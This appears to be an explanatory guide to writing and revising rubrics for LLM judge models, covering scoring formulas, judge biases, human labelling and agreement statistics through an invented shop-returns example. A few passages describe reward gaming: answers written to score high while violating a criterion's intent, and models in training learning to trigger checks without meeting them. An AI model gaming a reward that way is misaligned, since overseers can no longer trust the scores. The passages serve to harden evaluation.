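# Automated Generation and Human Revision of Evaluation Rubrics for AI Judge Models

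## What a judge model and its rubric do

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Developers use one where no program can check the answer and human reviewers are slow and expensive. A program can test whether code runs, for example, but not whether a chat assistant explained a refund properly. The judge model works from a rubric, a written set of separately judged criteria with weights and scoring rules. Rubrics come from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that the criteria of a rubric for language models be explicit, organised, independent of one another, and worded so that different evaluators can check each one and get the same result.

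### From prompt and answer to verdict

A judge model reads the prompt (what the user asked, with any documents the answer had to respect), the answer and the rubric, then returns a verdict, usually with reasons. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that sends the judge model each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point does not influence the next. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge model returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two citing evidence from the answer. Ordinary code then combines the verdicts into a score. The reasons help people find mistakes, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace human review.

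Pointwise judging scores one answer by itself. Pairwise judging compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Judging ten assistants takes 45 pairwise comparisons per question but only ten pointwise scores, and the gap grows quickly as assistants are added. However, pointwise scores can miss small differences, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes.

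Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about returns. This case is invented. Under the shop's policy customers have 30 days from delivery to return an item, and they start the return from the order page of its website. A customer writes that some headphones arrived three weeks ago and asks whether they can go back. Answer A gives the 30 days and points to the order page. Answer B is longer and warmer. It also points to the order page, but it gives the customer 60 days and promises a free courier pickup that appears nowhere in the policy. The shop's rubric has three criteria:

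1. The answer states the correct return period.
2. The answer says how to start a return.
3. The answer invents no term absent from the policy.

Answer A meets all three and answer B meets only the second. If the rubric instead asked whether the answer is "helpful, clear and friendly", the same judge model may well score B higher.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, express this by writing the evaluator as J(p, x; r), where J is the judge model, p the prompt, x the answer and r the rubric. Changing r while keeping J fixed produces a different measuring instrument. In their example, which is close to the shop's problem, a vague rubric leads a judge model to reward a fluent answer with an invented 60-day return window. To measure how much the wording matters, they had a model write answers designed to score high on each criterion while violating its intent. After they rewrote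 the criteria, the share of these attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Readers can therefore learn little from a judge's score without the exact rubric.

### Three levels of rubric

General principles are evaluation standards meant to apply to many kinds of task. For example, "Assert nothing that the source documents do not support" fits both a legal memo and a returns answer. A domain rubric contains criteria for one field or use. The shop's three criteria form a domain rubric because they suit almost any question about returning something. A prompt-specific rubric applies to only one prompt. For the headphones question, it might require the answer to mention that nine days remain.

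Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the three as one distribution over possible criteria, conditioned on different amounts of information. They write P(R) for the distribution before anything about the task is known, P(R | D) once the domain D is known, and P(R | x) once the prompt x is known. The notation mostly serves to classify methods. Shan and Shao do not suggest that every system that revises its own criteria performs exact Bayesian updating.

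Who writes a rubric depends on its level. Staff at the company that trains or judges the model usually write the general principles, and software sometimes edits them afterwards. In *Open Rubric System*, a project at Alibaba, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with a meta-rubric written by experts and used an automated search to improve it. The judge model uses this meta-rubric to generate criteria for each comparison. For domain rubrics, the same team brings in domain experts or developers, who study the cases the judge got wrong and edit the principles by hand. Professionals write prompt-specific rubrics for benchmarks in high-stakes fields. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chat answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to Chen and colleagues. For most other purposes, a model writes the prompt-specific rubrics because there are too many prompts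 for people to do it by hand.

### Why models draft rubrics and people revise them

The obvious reason to automate rubric writing is the expert time it takes. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per item for a reference answer and its rubric. Three experts worked on every item in turn, and the 872 items cost about $154,000, or about $177 each. For *ProfBench* (2025), annotators with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had twenty clinicians write rubrics for 823 clinical cases and had a model do the same. The model's rubrics cost roughly a thousandth as much.

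Training pushes in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards become more likely. Developers now use rubric scores as that reward, as Jia and colleagues did, for tasks such as writing and advice where no program can verify success. If the criteria are prompt-specific, every training prompt needs its own rubric, and at *LexRubric*'s rate, rubrics for 10,000 prompts would cost nearly $1.8 million. A bad rubric also does more harm in training, because the model learns whatever earns a high score, so an assistant trained on "helpful, clear and friendly" could learn to promise couriers.

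Machine-drafted rubrics still need human revision, partly because an unrevised draft can do harm. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) compared judges with and without rubrics on pairs of answers. It found that rubrics a model wrote from the prompt alone, without seeing any sample answers, could leave the judge less accurate than having no rubric. Benchmark builders have settled on having models draft rubrics and people correct them. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, two language models drafted the rubrics and six people corrected them over two rounds, which took about 150 hours. For *Xpertbench* (2026), an expert rewrites and weights a model's draft before a second expert reviews it. Experts' own first drafts also need revision. *ProfBench* allowed no language models at any stage of annotation, and its reviewers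 marked 41.4% of the human-written criteria as needing improvement.

The clinical study offers the strongest case for dropping the experts. In its later experiments, the model's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics on how to rank clinical notes about as much as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics and partly to a ceiling effect, because the notes had become so good that the median score was about 95%, which left little to disagree about. They still use clinicians' rubrics as the baseline for checking the model's. However well a model drafts a rubric from the returns policy, the shop must still decide whether a friendly tone should ever make up for a wrong date.

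### Origins, and what has changed since

The method goes back to three papers from 2022 and 2023, whose numbers are now out of date. In the earliest, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model with about ten written principles. A model compared two answers to a harmful request and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a second model, whose scores served as the training reward. People supplied labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. The researchers admitted that they had picked the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

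MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a set of 80 multi-turn questions. With GPT-4 as the judge model, verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make using models as judges respectable. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) divided the writing of the standard between a person and GPT-4. The person defined a quality such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 wrote evaluation steps from the definition and then gave a score. The scores correlated with human ratings of summaries at 0.514, the best result at the time. Without the machine-written steps the correlation was 0.500, so the steps contributed only a small part of the performance.

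Much of this has since changed. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its simple list of principles with a new constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Anthropic argues that a model that understands these reasons can generalise to situations that no rule covers. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. MT-Bench has become a poor way to tell good judge models apart. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judge models on it and found that their chance-corrected agreement with human labels differed by at most 13.5 percentage points. On JudgeBench, a harder set with labels for objective correctness, the same models spread over 60.4 points. Chen and colleagues trace how the use of rubrics has expanded, from evaluation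 in 2023 to training rewards by 2025 and, in 2026, to systems that generate and revise their own criteria.

### Known biases

Zheng and colleagues tested for three biases in 2023, and researchers are still measuring all three.

The first is answer order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, showing each pair in both orders. When the judge had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The pairs were hard to judge because the summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other. Letting the judge answer "equal" and making it reflect criterion by criterion cut the disagreement by 44% to 65%. A reversal is also a sign that the original verdict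 may be unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order had matched the reference label only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, against 60% to 69% for verdicts that held.

Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, and 57% once they held every summary to a fixed length budget. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their wins in the first case, because they can hold more of the article. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no effect. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between extra length and winning stayed below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for the summaries without a length budget. The bias probably depends heavily on the material and the instructions. If so, the shop cannot use either number and has to measure the effect on its own answers.

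Judge models can also favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check whether an answer met each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge model could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. However, Zarei and colleagues saw no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Pointwise judging avoids the effects of answer order because the judge sees only one answer at a time, but Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference with this method.

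### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a measurement gives consistent results, for instance when the same judge model scores an answer twice or a different judge model scores it. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. If every judge model using the "helpful, clear and friendly" rubric gives answer B nine out of ten every time, the scores are perfectly reliable, but they are not a valid measure of whether customers learn the shop's terms.

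Real judges can also be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had an agreement coefficient of at least 0.95 across repeated verdicts, but the share of wins going to the response in the first position differed from 0.5 by 0.192 and 0.125 respectively, so both models were consistently biased. A developer who reported only repeatability would have ranked them among the best judges. Reliability is still necessary, because a judge that changes its verdict at random cannot be tracking quality, but developers also need separate evidence of validity, normally from human labels.

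### The procedure in order

Teams go back and forth between the steps below, and people often change their criteria once they start grading real answers. But nobody should use the held-out labels from step 2 before step 7.

1. Choose the form of the rubric: pointwise or pairwise, the scale for each criterion, and the way verdicts combine into a score.
2. Collect human labels, often as preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and measure how far the labellers agree. Divide the examples into a development set, for use while the rubric is changing, and a held-out set for the final test.
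3. Have a model draft criteria from the task, its documents and sample answers.
4. Filter the draft, split criteria that test two things at once, and set the weights.
5. Improve the general principles by automated search, starting from a first version, the seed rubric, and keeping the edits that bring verdicts closer to the human labels.
6. Revise the domain rubric with people who know the field, working from cases where the judge model and the labels disagree.
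7. Test the revised rubric on the held-out set, and on answers written to exploit its wording.
8. Freeze the rubric, which means fixing and identifying one version before producing any score that counts, and record it with the judge model and settings so that others can reproduce and audit the scores.

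## Choosing the form of the rubric

### Yes-or-no criteria and graded scales

The first choice is what kind of verdict the judge model gives on each criterion. In Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch allow yes-or-no, graded and categorical criteria. A graded criterion has ordered levels, such as "unclear", "somewhat clear" and "very clear". A categorical criterion has labels with no order, such as the type of error in an answer. The rubric's writer gives each level or label a value between 0 and 1, and the software shuffles the options by default so that their order does not sway the judge. Autorubric leaves out free numerical scores because judge models that give a number directly often give the same score repeatedly, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

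People and judge models agree more on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer ones. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ResearchRubrics*, using 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written by people. The questions test "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts and three judge models graded the same reports. With three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), the models' agreement with the experts was 0.53 to 0.57 on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal importance. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Much of that rise may come simply from having fewer verdicts, since random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two. Partial credit also did little to distinguish the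 agents, since it raised every agent's score by six to eight points and left their ranking unchanged.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote and labelled. Their judge matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched the label exactly 38% to 58% of the time and came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The set has only one yes-or-no criterion, so the gap may exist because factual accuracy is easier to judge than helpfulness.

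When a quality comes in degrees, the choice of scale affects how well models agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, but the best scale varied between benchmarks. The study did not include yes-or-no scoring.

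In an older test, describing each score level in words had surprisingly little effect. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judge models either only a criterion's name or a definition with a sentence describing each score. With the fuller version, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.468 to 0.469. Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. But some of the descriptions were vague. On one scale, a story "roughly makes sense" at 3 and "largely makes sense" at 4, a distinction that is very hard to apply.

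Rao and Callison-Burch recommend describing levels by what a reader can observe, such as "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" rather than "demonstrates excellent research." The shop could score an answer's directions for starting a return as 0 if it gives none, 0.5 if it sends the customer to the website, and 1 if it names the order page.

### One behaviour per criterion

A criterion that covers two things has no right verdict when an answer gets only one of them right. The authoring rules in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), which pair bad criteria with good ones, address this problem. GIM is Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have their own rubrics. One bad criterion covers both the name of the Greek god of war and the names of his parents, and the good version splits it in two. Another bad criterion says only that the answer calculates the length of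 a side. The good version adds "as 12 meters", so the judge doesn't have to calculate the length itself.

The shop could easily write a criterion with both faults:

- **Bad:** The answer explains the return terms correctly and clearly.
- **Repaired:** (1) The answer states that the customer has 30 days from delivery to return the item. (2) The answer tells the customer to start the return from the order page.

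With the bad version, a judge has to guess how to score an answer that gives the 30 days but no way to start. It also has to look up the terms and decide what "clearly" means. If the shop cares about clarity, it should name something visible, such as putting the deadline in the first sentence.

The GIM rules also forbid overlap between criteria. If one criterion requires the answer to name Bob as the victim and another requires it to state that Larry killed Bob, an answer with the wrong victim loses credit twice. The second should require only that the answer name Larry as the killer. Together the criteria should cover the whole ideal answer, and ideally there should be 5 to 20 of them. Patel and colleagues then tested the rubrics with several judge models and rewrote any criterion on which the judges consistently reported low confidence. They did this because GIM multiplies each criterion's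 score by the judge's confidence, so even a perfect answer loses points if an unclear criterion leaves the judge unsure.

Splitting a rubric into parts does not always make AI judges agree more with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with existing human ratings of school essays and of answers to detailed instructions. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank every pair of texts the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On the instruction-following answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 when both gave one overall score and 0.464 when both answered separate yes-or-no questions.

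Results on the essays were mixed. On one essay task, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score. On the other two tasks, it agreed with them less on all eight criteria than on the overall score. Huynh and colleagues note that the first task had the most complicated overall rubric, so splitting may help most where a single score would combine many decisions. Even where agreement is no better, separate verdicts show a developer which requirement an answer failed.

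### Positive and negative criteria

A rubric can reward an answer for avoiding a mistake or penalise it for making one. So far the shop's third criterion has rewarded an answer for inventing no term absent from the policy. But an answer can earn this reward by saying nothing about the policy, as "Thanks for getting in touch!" does. The shop does better to write "The answer states a term that is absent from the policy" and give the criterion a negative weight.

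Negative criteria need careful wording, because "met" means that something went wrong. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues phrase them so that meeting the criterion triggers the penalty. The standard prompt in Autorubric tells the judge to decide whether the thing described is present, for both positive and negative criteria. Under that prompt, an answer that mentions a mistake only to warn against it does not meet the negative criterion, so telling a customer that the shop offers no courier pickup would not count as inventing that service. A writer should keep "does not" out of negative criteria, because "The answer does not invent a term", with a weight of -4, would penalize answers that invent nothing.

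### One judge call per criterion or one for all

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call is slower and costs more than asking them all in one call, but the evidence mostly favours it. Huynh and colleagues found the largest difference on the instruction-following answers, where GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.167 with a combined call and 0.464 with separate calls. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement rose from 0.166 to 0.445. In the combined calls, the models were heavily biased towards "yes".

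The essay results were closer. With GPT-4o, separate calls did better on eight of thirteen criteria. Four of the five exceptions were the first or second criterion in the list, so a judge may handle the start of a long list better than the rest. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better on long lists.

Rao and Callison-Burch graded three deep research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria, using two judge models. This took 5,586 separate calls, compared with 390 if they had used one call per report. Gemini 3 Flash cost five to six times less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three agents in the same order, although only Sonnet's verdicts showed a statistically significant gap between the top two. Separate calls are an easy choice for the shop, which has only three criteria.

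### Weights and the pointwise score

Weights indicate how much each criterion matters. A developer can make them all equal, ask experts to set them, or derive them from pairwise comparisons of the criteria's importance, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does. Sharma and colleagues had experts choose weights from -5 to +5. Weights of ±4 or ±5 mark mandatory criteria, which determine whether an answer is acceptable, and weights closer to zero mark optional ones.

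The pointwise score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not. For a graded criterion, mᵢ is the value of the chosen level. Negative weights count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a perfect answer scores 1.

Suppose the shop assigns a weight of 5 to stating the right return period, 3 to saying how to start a return, and -4 to inventing a term. The positive weights add up to 8, so an answer that states the right period but invents a term scores (5 - 4)/8 = 0.125. The table lists this answer with answers A and B, the empty greeting, and an answer that contains only an invented term.

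| Answer | Right period (5) | How to start (3) | Invented term (-4) | Score | Score clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | unmet | 1 | 1 |
| Right period, invented term | met | unmet | met | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Greeting only | unmet | unmet | unmet | 0 | 0 |
| B | unmet | met | met | -0.125 | 0 |
| Invented term only | unmet | unmet | met | -0.5 | 0 |

Had the shop kept its third criterion as a reward worth 4, the greeting would have scored 4/12, or 0.33.

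The last column shows the effect of clipping, which replaces every negative score with 0. Rao and Callison-Burch clip their scores to the range from 0 to 1, while the formulas in *ResearchRubrics* and *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) have no clipping. The five answers in the table average 0.1 without clipping and 0.225 with it. Clipped scores are easier to report as percentages, but they hide the difference between a useless answer and a harmful one. In training, a model would get the same reward for a greeting as for a false promise. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one each developer made before they can compare two sets of scores.

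Developers also need a rule for criteria that the judge cannot assess. By default, Autorubric skips such a criterion and removes its weight from the denominator. If an answer states the right period and invents nothing, but the judge cannot assess its directions, the answer scores 5/5 = 1. Counting the missing verdict as a failure would give 5/8 = 0.625.

A weighted sum describes some human grading well. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the weight of each criterion from teaching assistants' marks in a chemistry exam dataset. For three of the four questions, weighted sums accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

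However, strengths can offset faults in a sum. If answer A also promised a free courier, it would still score (5 + 3 - 4)/8 = 0.5. If the shop would never send such an answer, the rubric needs an override, such as a rule that any invented term brings the score to 0. Dhole and colleagues point out that a flat list of weighted criteria also has no good way to express conditions, such as checking for unsafe antibiotics if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy. Even without overrides, reporting mandatory criteria separately helps because, as Sharma and colleagues note, a score of 60% could mean a dangerous gap or just a lack of polish.

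### The pairwise score

For a pairwise score, Jia and colleagues have the judge give one of five verdicts on each criterion, from -2 to 2. Positive numbers favour the first answer, negative numbers favour the second, and 0 is a tie. The score is the weighted average of the verdicts:

s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the shop compares answers A and B on the return period, with weight 5, and on how to start a return, with weight 3. The judge gives +2 on the first because only A has the right period, and -1 on the second because B describes the order page a little more fully. The weighted average is (5 × 2 + 3 × (-1))/8 = 7/8, so A wins. On a scale from -2 to 2, this is a moderate preference, slightly less than the 1 that A would get for being a little better on both points.

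The shop cannot reuse its weight of -4 in this formula, because the denominator now includes every weight, and a negative one would shrink it and inflate the score. The shop should instead ask which answer follows the policy more closely and give that question a weight of +4. If the judge gives A a +2 on this question as well, the score becomes (10 - 3 + 8)/12 = 1.25.

Jia and colleagues prefer pairwise judging for open-ended tasks, where it was more accurate on average than a pointwise version of the same system (89.4% against 86.1%). They run each benchmark comparison twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. In training, where a model may write many answers to one prompt, they pick one answer at random and compare the others with it instead of judging every pair.

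The shop will probably want both forms. It can use pairwise scores to choose between two versions of its assistant, and pointwise scores to help judge whether this month's answers are good enough to send.

### Examples in the text

Brief examples inside a criterion slightly improve the judge's agreement with experts. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few bracketed examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised agreement by 0.012 to 0.028 on yes-or-no verdicts and by 0.025 to 0.036 on the three-way scale. The shop might write "tells the customer to start the return from the order page (e.g. 'open your order and choose Return')".

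Longer, machine-written explanations hurt much more than the examples helped. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 0.15 to 0.22, including a drop from 0.724 to 0.508 for one agent's reports. They think the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The experts probably graded against the original wording, so a judge could apply the new text perfectly and still disagree with them. The result is a reason not to let a model expand criteria without review, but it does not show that models write bad criteria from scratch.

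Developers can also show the judge sample answers with the correct verdicts. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on the chemistry exam, five samples per criterion raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, although 32 of the 819 verdicts got worse while 54 improved. Autorubric balances the samples between verdicts so that the judge does not become biased toward one verdict.

Whether samples help depends on how closely they match the task and on the judge. Huynh and colleagues added three graded essays and some background on the scoring to prompts that already used separate calls. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all thirteen essay criteria, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose on five and fell on seven. The test cannot separate the effects of the samples and the background. On the instruction-following answers, where the samples came with different questions from the ones the judge had to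 answer, GPT-4o gained only 0.007 and Llama lost 0.019.

Rao and Callison-Burch found no combination of settings that was best for every judge. On CHARM-100, removing the sample answers lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1 points. They ran each combination only once, so differences this small may be noise. The choice of judge model affected accuracy far more. With the same settings, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 19.4%.

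### Checks to hand to ordinary code

Code should check any requirement that involves counting. One GIM problem calls for explanations of the same theorem at five levels, each exactly 100 words long, and its rubric includes the criterion "Explains the theorem to a child in exactly 100 words." That criterion breaks GIM's own rule against testing two things at once. A better rubric would leave the word count to a program and ask the judge only whether the explanation suits a child. Jia and colleagues divide the work this way. Programs check features such as length and format, and each check raises or lowers the reward or, if the developer prefers, acts as a pass-or-fail gate.

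Dhole and colleagues tried to move the whole rubric into code. Language models translated each criterion into a Python function once, and the functions then scored answers without a judge model. On a set of written arguments, the best code version gave the better answer in a pair the higher score 91% of the time, against 76% for a judge model reading the original criteria. On HelpSteer, a set of general assistant answers, the figures were 75% and 62%. The fastest version scored each answer in under 9 milliseconds, about 192 times faster than the judge.

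These comparisons favor the code somewhat, because each figure is the best of nine versions and the judge was a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.5 with no rubric scored 90% and 79% on the same two sets. On HealthBench, the best code reached 53% and the judge 52%, where chance is 50%. One generated function also gave its maximum score as 20 when its parts added up to 19. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model in training could learn to trigger the checks without doing what they are meant to measure.

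The shop can safely use code to check that an answer links to the order page, but it should leave the return period to the judge model, along with the search for invented terms. A program that searches for "30 days" would miss "thirty days", and one that rejects any other number of days would fail an answer that correctly tells the headphones customer there are nine days left.

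## Collecting human labels and measuring agreement

A team collects human labels before any automated work on a rubric because it uses them both to guide the search for a better rubric and to test the result. If a model supplied the labels as well as the verdicts, the team would learn only whether two models agree.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used software to tune grading prompts on synthetic examples. One model wrote the examples, another scored them, and an expert corrected any scores that looked wrong. On school essays, the tuning raised GPT-4o's average error against expert grades from 12% to 33% of the scoring scale, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's error barely changed. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts overfitted to the synthetic examples.

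### Who labels, and how many raters

The labellers should be people whose verdicts the shop would accept if it had no judge model. For returns, that means staff who handle returns every day. Outsiders are cheaper, but they may be less accurate than the judge they are supposed to check. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants grade essays and three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory college biology, grade long biology answers. Measured against expert grades, the assistants' average error on essays was 16% of the scale, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. On biology answers it was 19%, compared with 12%. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, only the gap on essays was statistically significant. Six graders are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results give little support for using nonexpert labels as the standard in a specialised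 field.

At least two people should label each answer so that their agreement can be measured. They should work blind, without seeing each other's labels, the judge model's verdict or the name of the system that wrote the answer. Otherwise one rater may follow another, which would make the agreement figure too high.

Two raters can still tie. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested judge models against physicians' majority label and excluded ties, which removed about 145 of their 799 medical test cases. The remaining cases are probably easier than the full set, since people agreed on them. A third rater breaks a tie on any yes-or-no criterion. To save money, the shop can have two people label everything and add a third only where they disagree.

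For one benchmark in the RAND study, Dev and colleagues averaged the grades that three biologists with doctorates gave to biology answers. For another, a set of harmful requests, they added up three yes-or-no labels to get a score from 0 to 3, so a split vote appears as a 1 or 2. In a third, where AI agents tried to order DNA, only one biologist graded each attempt. This saved expert time, but there is no way to tell from those grades whether a second biologist would have agreed.

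### Handling disputes

The team should save the raters' original labels before any discussion, because agreement reached after discussion isn't evidence that people reach the same verdict independently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports initial agreement separately from adjudication. In one set of 50 preference pairs about financial questions, annotators initially agreed on 49, and adjudication settled the last one.

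Some disagreements between raters come from mistakes, which a third rater can correct. Others arise because reasonable people read the same answer differently. Suppose the assistant tells a customer to "go to your account" to start a return. One rater may accept this because the order page is in the account area, while another may want the page named. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* warns against making raters choose a single label in such cases, because the judge then gets no credit for a verdict that people would also consider reasonable. The shop can instead let raters mark both verdicts as acceptable.

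It can also rewrite the criterion to require the words "order page", but it then has to relabel the affected answers. Some relabelling is likely anyway, because people's criteria tend to change as they grade.

### Splitting the labels

The development set and the held-out set should not share sources. Han and Kim used 400 summaries of 25 news articles, 16 per article. If they had split the summaries at random, nearly every article would have been in both sets, and an edit that happened to suit one article would have looked as if it worked on new material. Instead, they assigned each article and each conversation to only one set. They also extracted the human labels for the held-out set only after sealing the rubrics, judge settings and sample, so they could not adjust the plan to fit them.

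Han and Kim put 20% of the sources in the development set and 80% in the evaluation set. A small development set was enough because their method edits rubrics without human labels. They were testing whether edits that make judges agree more with each other also make them agree more with people. A team that uses labels to search for a better rubric needs more of them for development, and an even split is a reasonable start. The shop should split by customer conversation and check that both halves contain enough wrong answers, since a set with almost none is a poor test of whether a judge can find them.

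### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose the shop's staff and its judge model each mark 90 of 100 answers as stating the correct return period. They agree on 82 passes and 2 failures:

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff: met** | 82 | 8 |
| **Staff: unmet** | 8 | 2 |

Raw agreement, pₒ, is the share of answers with matching labels, here (82 + 2)/100 = 0.84. It is easy to understand, but two raters who both pass most answers will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

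κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned labels at random. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02/0.18 = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Now suppose that staff and judge each pass half of the answers, agreeing on 42 passes and 42 failures and disagreeing on 16 answers. Raw agreement is still 0.84, but pₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.68. When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

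Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to a lopsided mix. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no labels,

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the first example pₑ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.80. With balanced classes, AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa.

Researchers disagree about which to report. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves kappa out because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. It gives raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, which is 2pₒ − 1 for yes-or-no labels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend raw agreement together with kappa. A useless judge that passes every answer helps to show what is at stake:

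| | Judge in the first example | Judge that passes everything | Judge with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Failures caught | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 42 of 50 |

The useless judge beats the first judge on every measure except kappa and failures caught. AC1 fairly describes how consistently two people label a lopsided set, but the shop wants its judge to find wrong return periods, and the first judge misses eight out of ten. The low kappa correctly reflects this problem, and the count of failures caught shows it more clearly.

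Judge models often show high raw agreement with each other but low chance-corrected agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern, with chance-corrected agreement near or below zero, especially for one misuse category, and recommends reporting both measures.

Published agreement figures can be hard to reconcile without the underlying table. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Their best judge had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which implies chance agreement of 0.69. But they describe the benchmark's labels as balanced between the first answer, the second answer and ties. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 0.33 and kappa would be 0.77. Either the labels were less balanced than described or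 the raw agreement and kappa come from different sets of verdicts.

### Graded scales and more than two raters

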